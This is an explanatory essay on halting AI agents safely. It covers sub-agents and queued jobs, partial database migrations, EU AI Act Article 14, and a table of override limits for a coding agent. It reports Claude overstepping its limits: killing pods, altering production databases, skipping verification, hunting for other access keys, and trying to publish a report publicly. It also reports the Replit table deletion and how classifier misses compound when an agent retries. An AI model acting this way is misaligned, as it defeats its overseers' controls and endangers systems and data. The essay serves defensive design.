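Stopping the AI model that chooses an agent's next action may leave much of the agent's work running. A command that the agent has already started can continue. The agent may also have started sub-agents, which are other AI agents that each do part of the task. It may also have sent jobs to other computers, where they wait in a queue and run later.

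In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to end processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small units of software running on a computing cluster). It also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of specialised chips. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. If the deletions had been waiting in the cluster's queue, stopping Claude might not have cancelled them.

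If a stop misses even one sub-agent, that sub-agent can keep doing damage. Suppose a stop ends the main agent and three of its four sub-agents, but the fourth keeps deleting two files a second. It will delete another 120 files in the next minute, and the user may think everything has stopped.

A complete stop has to prevent new actions, end running commands and sub-agents, and cancel queued jobs. It should also withdraw the agent's passwords and access keys, so that anything the stop missed can no longer log in. A process already connected to a database may keep its connection, so somebody has to close those connections too. Afterwards, the user needs a list of whatever is still running, taken directly from the computers.

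### When halting halfway is unsafe

Stopping an agent immediately is clearly right when it is deleting the wrong emails, but can be harmful when it is partway through a change that works only if it finishes. A surgical robot has the same problem if its arms lock while an instrument is holding a vessel shut.

Suppose an agent is converting a million customer records to a new format in 100 batches, and someone stops it after 40. The database now has 400,000 records in the new format and 600,000 in the old one. If the company's website can read only one format, it will fail for many customers until someone finishes the conversion or reverses it.

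Databases have a partial solution called a transaction, which groups changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If a halt interrupts a transaction, the database discards the unfinished changes. But a transaction that covered all million records might block other users for a long time, so engineers often split such work into batches. They can still make the conversion safe to stop by putting each batch in its own transaction and making the website read both formats until it is complete.

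This is better than giving the user two stop buttons, one for an immediate halt and one for a controlled finish, because someone who has just noticed a problem may not know which is safer. The driver at Reading did not know the safer course when he moved his train after passing a red signal.

### What European law requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, the people who oversee a "high-risk" AI system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The Act's high-risk category includes certain uses in areas such as employment and critical infrastructure.

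The law also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, set their start date at 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

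Most coding agents and email assistants probably fall outside Article 14, because writing software or sorting messages is not in itself a high-risk use. For the systems it does cover, the phrase "in a safe state" rules out a stop button that leaves the work in a dangerous condition. But the article doesn't specify how quickly a stop must work or whether it must reach sub-agents and queued jobs.

### An agent with access to a production database

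Suppose an online shop uses a coding agent to maintain its production database of customer orders. The table gives one reasonable set of limits for the agent. The numbers are invented, and a shop with better backups could relax some of the limits.

| Action | Limit | What an override covers | When it expires | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change more than 100 rows | Soft limit | One command | After one run or ten minutes | Command, rows changed, who approved it |
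| Change the database's structure | Second person's consent | One script, already tested on a copy | After one run or an hour | Script, test result, both names |
| Delete a table or backup | Hard limit | One named item, which an administrator deletes personally | After that deletion | Item, reason, administrator's name |
| Skip a failed safety check | Second person's consent | One check for one software release | When that release ends | Failed result, reason, both names |
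| Use a password not issued for the task | Hard limit | New access, which an administrator grants for one task | After the task or an hour | Access granted, reason, administrator's name |
| Restart after an emergency stop | Second person's consent | The stopped task | After one restart | Cause of the stop, list of what was still running |

The limit on changing rows is soft because large changes are often legitimate, as high doses are for a dying baby. The prompt should state how many rows would change because people can easily misjudge a vague warning, as the nurse did in the hydromorphone overdose.

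Anthropic's incident log includes attempts by Claude to change the structure of a production database. A second person could stop such an attempt, but only with independent evidence. At Denbigh Hall, signalling staff checked an invalid path more than once without noticing the mistake. A test on a copy of the database can reveal an error that both people missed.

The Replit case is the reason for the hard limit on deletion. The agent's database account should not have permission to delete tables, and no instruction or approval prompt should be able to grant it. The agent should not have access to backups either.

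The rule on skipped checks comes from Wootton Bassett, where an open valve also cancelled the next, correct intervention. Similarly, after a software release failed a check, Claude retried it with an option that skipped verification. The override should therefore end automatically. The hard limit on passwords comes from the same log as the Claude incident, in which an agent began searching files for other access keys after a login error.

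Restarting a stopped agent should require a second person's approval. At Mannheim, a driver set off again without learning why his train had stopped. Stopping the agent should not require anyone's permission. The driver of the Puyuma train asked to make an unscheduled stop, and the dispatcher refused.

Someone also has to read the records routinely, whereas Tangmere's operator read them only after incidents. The agent must not be able to edit the records, and the system should send a regular signal that recording is working, which the monitor on the Puyuma trains did not do.

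Some Anthropic customers already use parts of this approach. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes engineers at the self-driving company Nuro who forbid the most dangerous deletion commands outright. An engineer at the software company Gusto turns off auto mode when working on production systems and checks each action himself. His sessions last about 20 minutes, so he may stay attentive, but the same method would work badly for an agent that runs overnight. The article gives no figures on whether either practice prevented harm.

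### Where the comparison with pumps and trains fails

A blocked AI agent often looks for another route by itself, whereas an infusion pump that blocks a dose doesn't try to deliver it another way. Looking for another route is usually helpful, as in the four cases at OpenAI where the agent found a safer way to continue. But when Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive at Anthropic, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier blocked the attempt.

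An imperfect check is much weaker against an agent that keeps trying. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 11 percent of dangerous commands. If an agent tried three different dangerous routes and the classifier's misses were independent, at least one would get through about 30 percent of the time (1 − 0.89³). The real figure is probably lower when the attempts are similar, because a check that catches one is likely to catch the next.

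A hard limit should block a result, not just one command that produces it. Claude Code's check on deleting important folders covers the standard deletion commands, but another program can delete the same folders without triggering it. By contrast, removing a database account's permission to delete tables blocks every command or program that tries to delete them through that account.

By default, the European train override ends after 60 seconds or 200 metres. An AI agent could run thousands of database commands in 60 seconds, so its override needs a limit on the number of actions as well as on time.

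The agent is easier to manage than a medical device or a train in one respect, because some of the damage it does can be undone. Lemkin recovered his database, but nobody can undo an overdose or a collision. If the shop regularly tests its backups and can restore them in minutes, it can safely use soft limits for many changes that would otherwise need a second person. Sending customer data to an outsider still needs a hard limit, because a backup can't get the data back.
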